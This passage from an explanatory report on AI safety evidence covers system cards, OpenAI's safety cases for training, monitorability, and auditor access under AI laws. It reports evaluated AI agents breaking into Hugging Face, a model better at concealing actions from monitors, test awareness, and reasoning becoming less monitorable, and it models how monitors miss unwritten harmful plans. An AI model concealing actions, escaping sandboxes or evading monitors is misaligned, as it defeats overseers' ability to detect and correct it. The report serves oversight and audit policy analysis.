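Earlier system cards also used internal evidence mainly to check the tests. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being evaluated when it did not say so, inhibited the internal representations of that awareness, and looked in training transcripts for unspoken awareness of graders. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, and that the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

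The main conclusions about capabilities rest on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model cannot provide the level of help with novel chemical or biological weapons that would trigger the company's second threshold. It bases this on the model's performance in a range of evaluations, where the model still showed several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The card also concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers, based on internal measures of the pace of development and on outside tests.

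Several conclusions about alignment also rest mainly on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "most aligned" on the basis of an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at concealing its actions, especially when monitors could not see its reasoning. Even so, according to denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report that quotes the system card, the company believes that low absolute scores on new tests of covert action support its claim that people would detect harmful actions. The company is inferring this from what the model failed to do in tests, so the conclusion depends on whether the model was trying to succeed.

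Incidents can also change a conclusion, even one supported by a large collection of planned tests. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Drawing a conclusion from the evidence often requires judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds as "a function of vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but he wants to know what score would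 have crossed it.

He disagrees with Anthropic about a threshold for automating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as one reason for reassurance. The evidence and conclusions are public in both cases, but the argument is incomplete because readers cannot tell which result would have changed the conclusion.

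### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI responded with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

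The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. They would store transcripts in a form that nobody could alter. They would also keep a model's written reasoning from automated graders, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions.

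Other guidelines concern who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Rules like these are hand-specified knowledge, and they limit the harm when the evidence is wrong.

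*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work by November. During training, when a model's alignment is less certain, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains broader access. OpenAI believes frontier training should now take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment system.

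OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Step 3 of the coding-agent example depends on the same kind of assumption, that nothing can get around the barrier. If strong models search for a way around it and find none, that is behavioural evidence for the assumption, but they may miss a route that a later model finds.

Monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI calls monitorability. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) became less monitorable, which weakens one of the protections in its safety cases.

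Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful plans that a model writes down, and 40% of the harmful plans it doesn't write down, by watching its actions. If the model writes down 90% of its harmful plans, the monitor misses 10.5% of all harmful plans. If the model writes down only 60%, the same monitor misses 27%.

A chain of thought is also model output, so it counts as behavioural evidence. If a model leaves a harmful plan out of both its reasoning and its answer, a monitor that reads the reasoning and a grader that reads the answer may both miss the plan. Evidence from activations could be valuable here because it does not require the model to write the plan down.

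OpenAI has since suggested making monitorability the first safety check in rules that competing developers would share. The exact threshold and how to pass the check are still undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis.

### What laws require and what auditors can check

People outside a company usually see less than the company does. Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that laws now depend on claims that outside auditors cannot check. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it.

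They examined 21 instruments, a list that includes laws, voluntary standards, companies' own frameworks and one vetoed bill. For each one they estimated two levels of access. A is the level that the accepted evidence assumes. V is the highest level that evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The coding rule is as follows:

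- **Green:** V is at least as high as A.
- **Amber:** V is lower than A, but a structured-access arrangement could close the gap. Such an arrangement uses contracts and secure computers to give auditors more than outputs without releasing the weights.
- **Red:** V is lower than A, and independent auditors do not yet use the necessary access at scale.

Their table has 16 amber entries, three red, one partly green and one without a colour. The partly green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit for testing properties such as bias and robustness. Tests can support claims about these properties, but not a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

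The paper assigns the colours by judgement, and access levels alone do not determine them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both have "outputs plus documents" as their access entry, but Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red because the paper interprets the claims behind the two laws differently. The paper checks only four of the 21 entries against primary legal texts and describes the table as partly normative.

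Seth and Sankarapu's reading also goes further than the duties in the two laws. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models' security. SB 53 requires developers to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk and to disclose critical safety incidents. Neither requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. In their worked example for SB 53, Seth and Sankarapu list the explicit requirement as a transparency report and incident reporting, but they justify the red rating by including the absence of hidden objectives among the claims the law requires.

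A developer can comply with the law by publishing an honest risk assessment, and readers may still be more reassured by it than the tests justify. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework in which it explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI also describes how it assesses and mitigates risks, including some from internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. An outsider could confirm that the company followed these processes without learning whether a model tended to circumvent oversight.

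Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, but it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A heat map meant to show which parts of an image influenced a decision might satisfy a permissive reading of the article, even if it misrepresents how the network reached the decision.

Auditors who see only outputs and documents can check whether a company ran the tests it describes and whether the results support its claims about bias, but they are poorly placed to check for a hidden objective, however often they audit. A legal requirement to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, does not solve this problem by itself.

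### Bringing internal evidence into an audit

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would reproduce internal evidence as well as behavioural results. It would work like this:

1. The developer makes a claim that the auditor can check on examples the developer has not seen, such as "the model refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons".
2. Besides its refusal rates, the developer supplies a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal, and an experiment that identifies components without which refusals become much rarer. It also compares the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.
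3. The auditor or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The probe, for example, would need an AUROC of at least 0.95.
4. The auditor repeats the work inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights secret. A fixed budget, such as one day on a single advanced chip, limits both sides.
5. The auditor publishes a report whether or not the results hold up.

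The design prevents a developer from lowering the minimum or hiding a failed audit, and the intervention in step 2 provides causal evidence, which a probe does not. Seth and Sankarapu also expect the three internal results, when they agree, to be more reliable evidence than any one alone.

How much more reliable the three kinds of evidence are when they agree depends on whether they can fail together. They concern the same model and may use the same examples of refusal, so a mistake in those examples could affect all three. The paper acknowledges that a developer could train a model to have a neat, easily located refusal circuit that contributes little to its refusals in actual use. The pilot would need to include models with known faults of this kind before anyone could judge how reliable the agreement is.

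The pilot also does not address the problem that prompted it. Its example claim concerns refusals, which auditors can test by sending requests, and its rules exclude claims that auditors cannot evaluate on examples. "The model has no hidden objective" is hard to state in a form that auditors can evaluate this way. The authors consider probes and smaller interventions feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full procedure for models with more than 405 billion.

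*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets a higher standard, with eight requirements that divide the work between people with different expertise. Specialists in a field such as medicine would define the safety property, and technical auditors would find and validate the relevant circuits. The explanation would then have to be put into the specialists' terms, with an estimate of how much it covers. Finally, auditors would verify that any correction lasts and check it for side effects.

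According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating explanations faithfully with a measure of their coverage. The pilot would not supply that measure, because an AUROC of 0.95 shows only how well a probe separates two sets of examples. A regulator would still not know what share of the model's refusals the explanation accounts for.
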